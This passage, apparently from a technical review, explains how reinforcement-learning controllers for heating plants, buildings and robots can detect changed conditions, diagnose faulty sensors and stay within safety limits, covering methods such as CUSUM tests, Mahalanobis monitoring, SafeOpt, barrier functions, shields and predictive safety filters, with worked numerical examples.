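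W = 1ᵀ·Σ⁻¹

where 1 is a column of ones. An unusually low sum signals degradation.

Suppose a day has two rewards that vary independently. The night reward has a standard deviation of 1, and the afternoon reward, which depends on the guests, has a standard deviation of 10. A fault lowers both by 1. The plain total falls by 2, but its standard deviation is about 10, so the drop is only a fifth of a standard deviation. The weighted sum gives the night reward a weight of 1 and the afternoon reward a weight of 0.01. It falls by 1.01, which is about one standard deviation. Operators would need about 25 times as many days of data to get the same evidence from the plain total.

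Greenberg and Mannor proved that this test is the most powerful possible if the rewards are normally distributed and the fault lowers all of them equally. For faults that affect only part of an episode, they offer a version that focuses on the steps with the worst results.

They also needed a threshold that keeps false alarms under control when rewards within an episode depend on each other. Their solution is to

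1. draw whole episodes at random from the good records and string them together,
2. run the test repeatedly along this artificial history and note the most alarming result,
3. repeat many times,
4. set the threshold so that only 5% of the artificial histories would raise an alarm.

Sampling whole episodes preserves the correlations within them. In simulations of a pendulum, a running robot and a walking humanoid, the false-alarm rate was close to the intended 5% per 30 or 50 episodes.

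The experimenters then changed the simulated conditions and compared their new tests with three older ones: a test of the mean reward, a CUSUM, and Hotelling's test, which is a standard check for shifts in several quantities at once. When they raised the penalty on control effort, the new tests detected every case, usually within a few episodes. On the pendulum, the test of the mean missed the change even when the penalty tripled. On the running robot, the older tests sometimes did better with the first 100 steps of an episode than with ten full 1,000-step episodes, because the later steps added more noise than information.

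However, a test that weights some steps heavily can mislead. With a shorter pendulum, the total reward could go up, yet the test raised an alarm because rewards had fallen at the steps it weighted most. With a longer pendulum, most rewards fell but those at the heavily weighted steps rose slightly, and the weighted tests did badly. Running the new test alongside the older ones solved the problem but made detection slightly less sensitive.

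The test's assumptions are harder to meet in a working plant than in a simulator. Greenberg and Mannor recorded between 3,000 and 10,000 reference episodes, although 300 gave reasonable results on the running robot. If an episode is a day, 300 episodes take most of a year. The test also assumes that those days are independent and that conditions stay the same, which isn't true during a cold spell. In a less technical account, Greenberg says the method is meant for a policy that is trained, frozen, tested and then put into service. A controller that updates every night runs a different policy each day, so a drop in reward could come from the plant or from the latest update.

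### Detecting a change in the plant's behaviour

A CUSUM can also add up evidence about whole transitions. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021), in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, compare two models of the plant. If p₀ is the model of the current conditions and p₁ a model of some alternative, each step contributes

L(t) = log [ p₁(s′, r | s, a) / p₀(s′, r | s, a) ]

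and the running sum is W(t) = max(0, W(t−1) + L(t)). While p₀ is right, L is negative on average and W stays near zero. After a change to p₁, it climbs. Setting the threshold at h = |log α| keeps false alarms to at most α per step. The worst average delay is then approximately |log α| / D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new model from the old one.

For a normally distributed reading whose mean shifts by one standard deviation, L is z − ½, as in the textbook CUSUM with δ = 1, and D is ½. With h = 5, the formula gives a delay of 10 readings, compared with the textbook figure of 10.4. The guarantee on false alarms is looser. The guaranteed minimum is e⁵, or about 148, readings between false alarms, while the figure for the textbook chart is 465, even when it monitors for shifts in both directions.

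Alegre and colleagues build this into a learner that keeps a library of models, each with its own policy. At every step it

1. scores the latest transition under each stored model, and under a hypothetical new one whose predictions differ by a set amount,
2. updates a running sum for each alternative to the current model,
3. switches to another model and its policy if that model's sum crosses the threshold,
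4. creates a new model if the hypothetical one wins, and starts its policy as a copy of the current one.

When winter returns, the learner can thus reuse last winter's policy, which avoids catastrophic forgetting. In tests on a simulated running robot, the experimenters disabled joints, added wind and changed the target speed. The learner detected the major changes within a few steps and recognized conditions it had met before. It treated wind as ordinary conditions because wind barely affected the robot's movement, and it lost little reward by doing so. In a separate test, where conditions changed every 25 steps after an initial training period, it performed almost as well as an ideal learner that knew of every change immediately.

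These were large changes, and smaller ones take longer to detect. With the experimenters' threshold of 100, which makes false alarms almost impossible in theory, the formula gives a delay of 20,000 steps for a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation (D = 0.005). That is 69 days for a controller that acts every five minutes. Slow wear is even harder to detect, because the learner keeps retraining its current model on new data and could adjust to the wear without raising an alarm. The method also needs a warm-up period in each new set of conditions, when its models are still too uncertain to test for changes. Alegre and colleagues argue that every method needs one if conditions may change arbitrarily fast.

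A detector also depends on the data the controller collects. If a valve is never moved, for example, the data won't show that it has stuck. *DARLING* (2026) describes a learner that takes probing actions at intervals, tests the resulting rewards and transitions for change, and resets itself after an alarm. Probing provides data that an inactive controller would not collect, but it also disturbs the plant. A full reset is also a drastic response to an alarm that may be false. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates detection from adaptation, treating an alarm only as a sign that old experience should be used with caution before any adaptation begins.

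### A heating network that learns only when it must

Mallick and colleagues used monitoring to switch reinforcement learning on and off in a detailed simulation of a district heating network, where one station sends hot water to five groups of consumers. The controller uses model predictive control. Every five minutes, it uses a neural-network model of the heating system to plan the station's supply temperature over the next six hours, then applies only the first step of the plan.

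They judge the controller by eight numbers, or features, calculated over a 12-hour window. These are the mean and variance of four quantities:

- efficiency, meaning the heat generated divided by the heat demanded
- the cost of generating the heat
- the amount by which flows and temperatures broke their limits
- total demand

The reference data come from 35 days when the controller performed acceptably. If μ is the average of the features over those days and Σ their covariance matrix, the distance of a new window z from normal is

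T² = (z − μ)ᵀ·Σ⁻¹·(z − μ)

T² is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the features usually move together. Suppose there were only two features, demand and cost, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, T² is about 4, because cold days normally raise both. If cost is two standard deviations above average and demand is two below, T² is 80. On separate charts of demand and cost, the two days would look equally unusual.

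Mallick and colleagues set the threshold at 15.51. If the eight features followed a multivariate normal distribution, 5% of healthy windows would exceed it. The features don't quite follow one, so the researchers call the figure an informed heuristic. Because the threshold would produce false alarms even in theory, the experiments required three days of persistent violation before the system responded.

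The response has two stages. The first is Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that here adjusts extra terms in the controller's cost and limits. If J is the controller's own estimate of future cost and C the cost of the latest step, the update is

θ ← θ + β·[C + γ·J(next) − J(now)]·∇J(now)

where θ holds the adjustable terms, β sets the step size and ∇J is the sensitivity of the estimate to those terms. The learner can, for example, make the controller stay further from its limits. If learning stops reducing T² while T² is still too high, the second stage refits the model of the plant and sets the extra terms back to zero. Refitting is the more reliable repair, but it may need large test movements of the plant or even a pause in service.

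Each of the three simulated faults began after three days:

| Fault | Repair that worked |
|---|---|
| Supply temperature 1 °C below what the controller requested | Q-learning |
| Demand slightly outside the range in the model's training data | Q-learning |
| Demand far outside that range | New model, after Q-learning failed |

In the first two cases, T² was consistently back below the threshold after day eight. The learner had made the controller more conservative, with smaller temperature swings and fewer limit violations, though this slightly reduced efficiency in the second case. In the third case, the model was so inaccurate that no adjustment of the extra terms could compensate.

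Learning only on an alarm avoids needless updates, each of which could damage a good controller. But T² measures difference from the past, so a learner that halved the cost of heat would also raise it. An operator could add the better data to the reference set, but if data were added automatically, slow degradation would come to count as normal. The method also has to estimate 8 averages and 36 variances and covariances from 35 days of reference data, which contain only 70 separate half-days. Someone has to choose the features, and another plant would need different ones.

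### World-model error as an alarm

*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) describes a method for robots that also starts and stops learning automatically, but uses a different test for when to restart. The agent uses DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a *world model* (a neural network that predicts future observations and rewards) and trains its policy mostly on experience simulated by that model. After training, the policy runs without updates while the world model keeps predicting the next 15 steps, and the system compares these predictions with what happens. If the average error for observations or for rewards moves more than three standard deviations from its recent mean, learning restarts, using only data from after the change.

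Deciding when to stop learning is harder. The system waits for the reward and both prediction errors to settle, along with three internal signals: the world model's loss, the error of the value estimates, and how much the policy is still improving. No single signal is enough, because the policy can appear to have finished learning when the world model does not yet contain the situations it needs to practise, and a new action by the policy can show that a world model that appeared finished is not.

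The experimenters halved the gear ratio of a random joint in a simulated walking figure. The figure was walking again within 10,000 steps, or about two minutes of simulated time, with slightly less reward than before. A simulated four-legged robot whose right hind leg lost two-thirds of its speed regained a stable gait after 5,000 steps on average. In another run, the signals never settled and the system eventually gave up, which made the failure clear.

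The real-world test used a one-tenth-scale model car. Moving the policy from simulation to the real car raised the prediction error at once, and the reward dropped soon after. The car drove jerkily and crashed into the track boundary. It drove stably after about eight minutes of further learning, and reached the reward it had earned in simulation after about half an hour in total.

The experimenters then put socks on the rear wheels to reduce their grip. The car sometimes spun in corners and its reward fell by about 20%, but the average prediction error barely changed. The error for the car's rate of turn had risen sharply, but averaging it with the errors for the other variables hid the increase. The same could happen in the hotels. If the controller's 21 inputs normally have equal errors and one error triples, the average rises by less than 10%. Charting each variable separately would avoid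 this but cause more false alarms.

A rolling baseline can also miss slow degradation. Suppose wear raises the error by 0.01 standard deviations an hour and the system compares each reading with the mean of the past 24 hours. Each reading will be only about 0.12 standard deviations above that mean, however long the wear continues. With a fixed reference, the system would detect the wear within about two weeks, when the error had risen by three standard deviations.

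### Finding the cause

An alarm means that something has changed, and the right response depends on what changed. Stopping the updates helps if they have damaged the policy, but after a pump failure the plant may need those updates to keep running.

The cleanest evidence comes from running the learner, a copy frozen when it last performed well, and the baseline controller under the same conditions. Comparing each one with its own earlier performance narrows down the cause:

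| Learner | Frozen copy | Baseline | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | Unchanged | Unchanged | The updates |
| Worse | Worse | Unchanged | Conditions that the learned policy handles badly |
| Worse | Worse | Worse | The plant, the load or a shared sensor |
| Unchanged | Worse | Unchanged | A change to which the learner has adapted |

A site with several similar units can run the learner on one and the baseline controller on another. Suppose the learner's unit goes from 100 to 115 kilowatt-hours a day while a matched unit under the baseline goes from 110 to 120. Weather and other shared causes account for about 10 of the extra 15, and the other 5 come from the learner or from something peculiar to its unit. Operators could tell which by swapping the controllers between the units.

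If a plant has only one unit, operators have to alternate controllers on it. They can switch daily, as field trials in buildings have done, or weekly if the plant is slow to respond. They should discard the first hours after each switch, because if one controller has overheated a building, the next will need less heating at first and look more efficient than it is. If daily energy use varies by 10% after correcting for weather, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 63 days on each controller to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a 5% difference. The learner should not update during the trial, or the operator will be measuring several policies instead of one.

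Running the frozen copy in shadow is safer and cheaper, but it reveals only that the two policies now disagree. Recorded data can sometimes show more. Canonaco, Restelli and Roveri (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationarity Detection and Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning*, estimate how one fixed policy would have performed at two different times, using data that the learner collected with two different policies. They multiply each reward by a weight,

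w = Π π_fixed(a | s) / π_used(a | s)

where the product runs over the actions taken so far in the episode. Actions that the fixed policy would have favoured count for more. If the two estimates differ by more than chance allows, the environment has changed, since both concern the same policy. The method repeats the test over successive rounds of learning and raises an alarm once the positive results sufficiently outnumber the negative ones.

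On a simulated pendulum and a simulated car in a valley, this method detected a growing offset in a velocity reading after four to five rounds on average, with no false or missed alarms in four sets of 50 runs. But each round on the pendulum used 100 episodes of 200 steps, so a controller that acts every five minutes would need about nine months to complete four rounds. The weights also become useless when the two policies differ greatly. To keep the policies close, Canonaco and colleagues cut the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.00001 while the detector was running, so the policy barely changed.

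### When the measurements are wrong

Every method described so far relies on the sensors. Suppose a room must stay below 25 °C and its thermometer reads one degree low. A learner that saves energy by cooling as little as possible holds the reading at 24.9 °C, while the room is actually at 25.9 °C. The measured reward is excellent and the measured constraint margin is positive, even though the room is over the limit. A more conservative controller that aimed for 23 °C would have kept the room at 24 °C, within the limit, because it leaves a margin for sensor error that the learner uses up to save energy.

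In the one-line plant, such a fault is impossible to detect from the loop's own data. Let the sensor report m = x + β, where β is a constant bias. The controller then applies u = −k·m, and substituting gives

m(t+1) = (1 − b·k)·m(t)

This is the same equation as for a healthy plant. Whatever the gain, the measured error goes to zero and the true error goes to −β. A sudden bias appears as a single jump when it begins, but a slow drift looks like a series of tiny disturbances.

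The one-degree fault in the heating network was easier to handle than a failed thermometer. The supply was colder than requested, but the sensors were still accurate, so the learner could measure the result and correct for it. The velocity offset in the pendulum test was detectable because it lowered the reward. In a building, the reward is usually calculated from the same thermometer that has failed, so it may not reveal the fault.

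Detecting a biased sensor therefore takes information from outside the loop. An operator with two thermometers can see when they disagree, and one with three can use the middle reading and suspect the outlier. Operators can also check readings against physical laws. The heat that water delivers is its flow times its heat capacity times its drop in temperature. If the drop is five degrees, a one-degree bias in either thermometer changes the calculated heat by 20%, and comparing the result with a separate heat meter would reveal the error. Until someone can recalibrate the sensor, the operator can tighten the limit by the largest plausible bias. In the example, that means a limit of 24 °C and a higher cooling bill.

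A suspect sensor is also a reason to stop learning. If a thermometer is faulty, a frozen policy goes back to normal once a technician fixes it, but a policy that kept learning may have spent weeks adapting to false readings, and those readings remain in its replay buffer. Operators need to know which records came from the faulty period so that they can remove them.

### Missing rewards and tampering

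Rewards can also be late or absent. Comfort survey results may arrive weeks after the decisions they cover, and a network fault can interrupt the data. If the reward is −x², the best possible score is zero, so software that records missing rewards as zero counts every lost reading as perfect control. The learner may then steer the system toward conditions in which data go missing. Leaving gaps out is better, but it still overstates performance if sensors tend to fail at peak load, so it helps to chart the share of missing data separately.

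*Bayesian Online Non-Stationary Detection for Robust Reinforcement Learning* proposes a substitute for the reward, the "hindsight approximate reward", computed only from states and actions. Combined with a Bayesian change detector, it detected a range of changes in simulated control tasks. Such a substitute can allow monitoring to continue when feedback is missing, but any fault in the sensors that measure the state will affect it too.

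An attacker might also falsify measurements or rewards. False sensor data can mislead any controller during the tampering, but they can also change a learner's policy and so affect the plant after the tampering stops. Statistical alarms offer limited protection because they are designed for errors that arise by chance, and a persistent bias smaller than δ/2 does not build up in a CUSUM.

The main defences are ordinary industrial security measures, such as authenticating sensor messages and tightly controlling who can change the reward or the training data. Independent measurements also help, as they do with accidental faults, provided they travel by a separate route. For example, a check on energy use could come from the utility's meter instead of the controller's log. Designers can also limit the influence of any one batch of data by capping extreme rewards and restricting how far each update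 can move the policy. Waiting some days before training on new data gives the slower checks time to work. A log that links each version of the policy to its training data lets engineers find which versions the false records affected.

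## How can a controller explore without breaking safety limits?

An alarm goes off only after trouble has begun, and in the one-line plant a single step with too high a gain can break the safety limit of 10. To prevent this, designers can penalize violations, restrict the settings a learner may try, or check each action before it reaches the actuator. All three methods rely on some knowledge of the plant, which can go out of date.

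### Putting a price on violations

Let J_r(π) be the expected reward of policy π, J_C(π) its expected discounted cost and d the limit on that cost. A Lagrangian method turns a constrained Markov decision process into a problem without a constraint:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of J_r(π) − λ·[J_C(π) − d]

The *Lagrange multiplier* λ acts as a price per unit of cost. The learner alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price:

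λ ← max(0, λ + η·(J_C − d))

where η is a step size. The price keeps rising while the policy exceeds the limit, so if it settles, the policy must meet the limit. This guarantee covers only the expected cost, and only after learning has settled on an unchanging plant.

Suppose a heating controller may leave rooms outside their temperature band for an average of one hour a day, and a penalty weight of 0.5 on that time achieves this. Then a pump weakens. At the same weight, the rooms spend three hours a day outside the band, and only a weight of 1.5 would bring that back to one hour. Each day, the controller raises the weight by η times the excess over the limit. If the excess falls linearly as the weight rises and η is 0.1, the excess shrinks by a fifth each day, from 2 hours to 1.6, 1.28 and so on. It adds up to ten hours, even if the policy responds perfectly to each new weight. A larger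 η can shorten the delay, but above 1 each correction overshoots by more than the last, as happens when a feedback controller's gain is too high.

A PID-Lagrangian method applies a standard control formula to the price:

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)

Here Δ is the current excess J_C − d, I is the running total of past excesses, ∂ is any rise in cost since the last measurement, and the three K's are tuning constants. The ordinary method uses only the running total. Adding the Δ and ∂ terms raises the penalty weight as soon as the cost jumps.

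*Constrained policy optimization* (CPO) uses a prediction instead of a slowly adjusted price. From data gathered with the current policy π_k, it estimates what a new policy would cost, and looks for the best update that satisfies

J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

A_C, the cost advantage, is how much more future cost an action brings than the current policy's usual behaviour. A second condition keeps the new policy close to the old one, where the estimate is most accurate. After the plant changes, the estimate is wrong until the learner collects new data, which it does with a policy that may already be breaking the limit.

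Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, argue that meeting limits only in expectation is not enough for chemical plants. They require the whole run to stay within its limits with probability at least 1 − ω. A neural network G predicts the worst violation from now until the end of the run, and the controller may choose only actions with

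G(x, u) + b ≤ 0

where the *backoff* b is a safety margin. With a limit of 25 °C and a backoff of half a degree, the controller has to plan for 24.5 °C. Repeated simulated runs show how often the policy breaks a limit, and the method adjusts b until violations are rare enough. The margin is therefore only as good as the simulator, and a margin tuned for a clean plant may be too small for a fouled one.

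### The Vanderbilt benchmark

Coursey and colleagues, at Vanderbilt University, tested average-cost methods on three simulated robots in changing conditions:

- A running "half-cheetah" earns reward for speed but incurs a cost whenever it exceeds 3.21 metres per second. Every million steps, it loses its front or back leg or gets one back.
- A four-legged ant has a speed limit of 2.62 metres per second and loses two legs at a time.
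- A robot arm closes a tap, pushes a button and shuts a drawer, then repeats the sequence, with two million steps for each task. A coffee mug stands in the way, and the cost is the mug's tilt in degrees.

The experimenters ran each method with five random seeds. They assumed that the time of each change was available to the learners. The constraints were soft, so a violation added a penalty but did not end the run.

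The study compared eight methods, including ordinary PPO, which ignores cost, and its own method, Safe EWC. Safe EWC subtracts five times the cost from the reward, like a Lagrangian method with a fixed multiplier. It also uses elastic weight consolidation to keep important weights near their earlier values.

The table shows averages over tasks and seeds. Forgetting is the drop in performance between leaving a task and returning to it, as a share of what the learner had gained on that task. For the arm, performance is the share of attempts that succeeded.

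| Robot | Method | Reward or success | Forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 |
| | CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 |
| | Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 |
| Ant | PPO | 3,282 | 0.02 | 9,181 |
| | CPO | 2,709 | 0.30 | 886 |
| | Safe EWC | 2,690 | 0.05 | 312 |
| Arm | PPO | 89% | 0.44 | 112,210 |
| | CPO | 85% | 0.56 | 68,818 |
| | Safe EWC | 14% | 0.07 | 25,014 |

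On the half-cheetah, CPO's cost was 93% lower than PPO's, but CPO forgot more than twice as much. Safe EWC had the lowest cost of the eight methods on the half-cheetah and of the seven that could be trained on the ant. Its reward was about a fifth lower than PPO's on each. The two Lagrangian methods fell in between on the half-cheetah, with costs of 831 for the ordinary version and 577 for the PID version, a difference well within the variation between runs.

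A low cost on these two robots may reflect slowness rather than skill, because a slow robot stays under the speed limit. On the half-cheetah, one method that replayed old experience learned badly, earning a reward of only 505, and its cost was also low, at 667.

The arm is a harder test because it has to move past the mug to complete its task. The three methods with the lowest costs rarely succeeded. Safe EWC completed the task 14% of the time, the ordinary Lagrangian method 12% and the PID version 1%. CPO succeeded nearly as often as PPO at a lower average cost, but the difference is uncertain because both methods' costs had standard deviations larger than their averages.

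CPO's constraint violations also jumped both times the arm switched from the tap to the button, although the rule about the mug had not changed. Safe EWC avoided these jumps, but it seldom completed the task, so it had fewer chances to hit the mug.

Two variations failed. In the first, the experimenters let later training change the weights associated with costly behaviour more freely. Costs hardly fell on the half-cheetah and were higher than PPO's on the ant. In the second, they added the cost to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward, and the cost rose from 393 to 6,423. All the reported figures match those of the method with no cost term to the last digit, which suggests that the term had no effect. A recorded cost is a fixed number, so adding it to the loss does not change the gradient used to update the weights. The experimenters suggest instead that the cost term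 was too weak compared with the other terms in the loss.

### Expanding a safe set

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, is meant to keep every experiment within the limits. The 2026 review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* contrasts this with constrained tuning, where only the final settings have to be acceptable. SafeOpt searches over a few controller settings, such as gains, rather than the thousands of weights in a neural network.

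It relies on a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that estimates an unknown function from a few measurements. For each setting k, the model gives a mean μ(k) and a standard deviation σ(k), which is small near settings already tried and larger further away. Let c(k) be the safety margin with setting k, which must not fall below zero. SafeOpt then proceeds as follows:

1. Start with at least one setting that is known to be safe.
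2. Calculate a cautious estimate of each margin, l(k) = μ(k) − β·σ(k).
3. Add a new setting k′ to the safe set if some safe setting k satisfies l(k) − L·|k − k′| ≥ 0, where L is the steepest rate at which the margin can change between settings.
4. Consider the safe settings that might be the best or might help enlarge the set, and try the most uncertain one.
5. Update the model with the result and repeat from step 2.

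For example, if the cautious estimate at k = 1 is 3 and L is 8, the safe set can extend to k = 1.375.

The theory guarantees that all the experiments are safe with probability at least 1 − δ. It assumes that the margin varies smoothly, that L is correct and that large measurement errors are very rare. It also prescribes

β = B + s·√(2·(Γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

where s describes the size of the noise, Γ measures how much the experiments could reveal, and B limits how complicated the margin function can be. Nobody can measure B on a real plant. According to the review, practitioners usually set β to a fixed value such as 2 or 3. If 100 independent experiments each had a cautious estimate of exactly zero, the chance of at least one violation would be about 90% with β = 2 and 13% with β = 3.

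### How last month's safe set becomes unsafe

SafeOpt also assumes that the plant doesn't change. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) explains that the algorithm intersects each new confidence interval with all the earlier ones for that setting. The intervals therefore can't widen, and the safe set never shrinks.

Suppose the actuator in the one-line plant was partly clogged last month, with b = 0.8, and has gradually cleared since, so that b is now 1. Call a gain safe if it does not enlarge an error of 8. The margin is then

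c(k) = 8 − 8·|1 − b·k|

| Gain k | Margin last month, b = 0.8 | Margin today, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| 1.6 | 5.8 | 3.2 |
| 2.0 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 2.2 | 1.9 | −1.6 |
| 2.4 | 0.6 | −3.2 |

All five gains were safe last month, but today a gain of 2.2 takes an error of 8 to −9.6 and then to 11.5, which exceeds the plant's limit. SafeOpt would still include 2.2 and 2.4 in its safe set, and it tends to test gains near the edge of that set because results there can enlarge it.

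### Margins that grow as data age

Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, let the safe set shrink. Their algorithm, TVSafeOpt, gives old measurements less influence. In one of their examples, the model's assumed correlation between the present margin and the margin 15 steps ago is 0.61, and at 30 steps it is only 0.14. The standard deviation therefore rises again where nobody has measured recently. The algorithm also widens the earlier confidence intervals at every step, and it applies a stricter test for safe settings:

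l(k) − L·|k − k′| − L_t ≥ 0

where L_t is the most that any margin can change in one time step.

For the clearing actuator, no margin changes by more than 0.13 a day. If the controller subtracts 0.13 from last month's margins for each day that passes, it rules out the gain of 2.2 after 15 days, before that gain becomes unsafe on day 17. After 30 days, only 1.0 and 1.6 remain of the gains in the table. But with no new measurements, the controller rules out every gain after 62 days, including those that have become safer.

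Sudden changes are much harder to account for. If a technician could clear the actuator overnight, L_t would have to be almost 4 instead of 0.13, and the safe set would be empty within three days of the last measurement.

Li and colleagues proved that every setting in the time-varying safe set meets its limits with high probability if L and L_t are correct. When no setting passes the test, the algorithm stops, and the controller needs another way to run the plant. Li and colleagues also offer a version that doesn't need L or L_t, but their safety proof relies on both.

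On a simulated station with three gas compressors that degrade while demand changes, TVSafeOpt's safe sets contained 73.9% fewer unsafe settings than SafeOpt's, but they also covered 40.0% less of the region that was truly safe. TVSafeOpt's total shortfall in reward was 74.9% higher. In a simpler artificial problem, TVSafeOpt was safer and its shortfall was 77.3% lower than SafeOpt's. The starting point in that problem sometimes became unsafe, and SafeOpt never removed it from its safe set.

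A system can also keep its data recent. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) describes a medical example in which the mix of patients drifts. The method gives less weight to older records and alternates between SafeOpt and the standard treatment, so it keeps collecting recent records from a trusted policy. A building could similarly alternate between a learner and its baseline controller, although the learner would then be in control only part of the time.

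### Barrier functions

SafeOpt approves a setting and then lets it run. A *safety filter* checks every action. One common type uses a *control barrier function*, a function h(x) that is positive inside the limits and negative outside. The filter allows an action only if

h(x(t+1)) ≥ (1 − α)·h(x(t))

where α is between 0 and 1, so an action may use up at most a fraction α of the remaining margin. If the plant starts within its limits and an acceptable action is always available, it never leaves them. When the learner proposes an unacceptable action, the filter applies the closest acceptable one.

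For the one-line plant with a limit of 10, let the margin be h = 10 − |x|, where x is the error, and let α = 0.5. At an error of 8 the margin is 2, so the next margin must be at least 1. With b = 1, the learner's proposed input of −20 would move the error to −12, past the limit. The filter applies −17 instead, so the error becomes −9 and the margin is 1.

The filter needs a model to predict x(t+1), and a wrong model can make it useless. After the actuator wore to b = 0.2, the learner raised its gain to 5. Suppose engineers updated the filter's model to match, and then a technician repaired the actuator, returning b to 1. At an error of 8, the learner proposes −40. The filter predicts that the next error will be zero and approves the action, but the actual error is −32.

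A robust filter allows for every plausible plant. If b could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1, the strongest input it permits at an error of 8 is −17, which is safe at both ends of that range. This limit weakens correction on the worn plant, where an input of −17 removes only 42% of the error.

The range may come from a learned model. Schoellig and colleagues warn that Bayesian linear regression, a common way to estimate such ranges, can make them too narrow if the functions chosen for the model don't suit the plant.

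### Shields

A *shield*, which Alshiekh and colleagues proposed for reinforcement learning in 2018, enforces a rule written in formal logic. Designers describe the plant as a finite list of states and the possible results of each action. A program then finds the states from which the controller can obey the rule forever, whatever the plant does, and the shield blocks any action that could take the plant out of those states.

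For example, suppose a tank holds 10 units of water, and its inlet valve, once opened, stays open for two steps and adds 2 or 3 units in each. A check of only the next step would let the controller open the valve at a level of 7, because that step brings the level to at most 10, but the second step could bring it to 13. The shield lets the controller open the valve only at 4 or below, because the two steps together can add 6 units.

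The shield guarantees safety only for the plant the designers described. If a new pump can add 4 units per step, opening the valve at a level of 4 can bring the water to 12. The designers would have to allow for that inflow from the start, or someone would have to recompute the shield when the pump was installed.

### Predictive safety filters

A *predictive safety filter* approves an action only if it can find a safe way to continue afterwards. At each step it solves

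minimise (u₀ − u_L)²

subject to

- xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ), the plant model,
- every planned state and input within its limits,
- x_N in the recoverable set.

Here u_L is the learner's proposal, u₀ is the action the filter will apply, and N is the number of steps in the plan. The recoverable set consists of the states from which the baseline controller can keep the plant within its limits.

If the filter finds a safe plan that starts with the learner's action, it applies that action. Otherwise, it changes the action as little as it can to allow a safe plan, then applies the changed action. At the next step, the filter can always use the rest of the old plan followed by the baseline controller, because that is also a safe plan. This argument requires an accurate model, or a plan that allows for a known limit on the model's errors.

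Take a robot cart that must stay within 10 metres of its starting point. At each step, it can change its speed by up to 2 metres per step and then moves at the new speed. It is at 4 metres and travelling at 3 metres per step:

| Proposal | Next position and speed | Positions while braking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up by 1 | 8 m, 4 m/step | 10, 10 | Allow |
| Speed up by 2 | 9 m, 5 m/step | 12, 13 | Block |

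Both next positions are within the limit, so a check that looked only at the next position would have allowed both.

Now suppose the brakes have worn and can reduce the speed by only 1.5 per step. The filter still allows the cart to speed up by 1, but the first braking step takes it to 10.5 metres. With a correct model of the brakes, the filter would have allowed an increase of at most 0.5. Wear in a backup system is particularly dangerous because the learner may rarely use that system, and so collect little data that would reveal the problem.

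Pan and colleagues object that barrier functions and safety filters require a model of the process, which removes much of the appeal of model-free learning. However, a filter's model can be cruder than one used for optimization, because it only has to bound what could go wrong.

### Filters that tighten after a change

A filter can stay permissive while conditions are stable and become stricter when they change. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, describes a filter for simulated driving that allows an action only if its estimated cost is at most

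τ = g · (budget − cost so far) / (steps remaining)

The cost reflects how close other vehicles are. The factor g is at most 1 and falls when traffic is dense or its density is changing quickly. If a proposed action fails the test, the filter replaces it with the available action that has the lowest predicted risk.

Suppose the budget is 10 units for 100 steps. If g = 1, the threshold starts at 0.1. If the car has used 8 units after 50 steps, the threshold falls to 0.04, and heavy traffic with g = 0.5 halves it to 0.02. The threshold can also rise. If 5 units are left on the last step, a single action can use up to 5. The rule keeps the total within the budget but lets the car concentrate the risk at the end.

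Tomashevskiy tested the filter on four tasks: merging, highway driving, crossing an intersection and following a racetrack. The average collision rate was 8.2% without the filter and 0.7% with it. On all four tasks, the minimum distance to other vehicles or unsafe boundaries was smaller with the filter, so it did not simply keep cars further apart. Because the baseline had no filter, these results don't show how much of the improvement came from adapting the threshold.

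The filter's guarantee also assumes that an acceptable alternative always exists, which may not be true in dense traffic. The filter adapts to traffic density, which is easy to observe, but engineers would need another signal for hidden changes such as brake wear.

Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *BAPR*, use a change detector to supply such a signal. Their learner has ten networks that estimate the value of each action, and it scores actions by

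average estimate + β·(standard deviation of the estimates)

where β is negative, so disagreement between the networks counts against an action. The detector combines unusual rewards, greater disagreement and a change in the networks' weights into a measure of surprise. When the surprise is high, β becomes more negative, and it returns to normal as the surprise fades.

Suppose one action has an average estimate of 100 with a standard deviation of 4, and another has an average of 95 with a standard deviation of 2. With β = −2, their scores are 92 and 91, so the learner ranks the first action higher. With β = −3, the scores are 88 and 89, so it ranks the second higher.

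In one run with a simulated ant whose body and surroundings changed 22 times, the detector detected 13 changes, typically after 13 training iterations, and missed the other 9. An iteration was roughly 250 steps, so the same delay would be about 11 days for a controller that acts every five minutes. A filter that tightens only after an alarm gives no extra protection during the delay or after a missed change.

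The evidence that the extra caution helped is weak. On the half-cheetah, removing it lowered the average reward by 9%, much less than the variation between runs. Removing the component that identifies the current conditions, which needed labels from a simulator during training, lowered the reward by 47%. Zhang and Zheng also give computer-checked proofs about how the value estimates converge in an idealized version of the method. Neither the proofs nor the rewards show how often the robots would break a safety limit.

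Extra caution can also make a controller less safe. Zhang and Zheng suggest that random stumbles on a walking robot triggered false alarms, which made the policy cautious just when it needed to act decisively to regain its balance. An engineer could reduce this risk by having alarms trigger a proven recovery action instead of general caution.

### Does a strict filter starve the learner?

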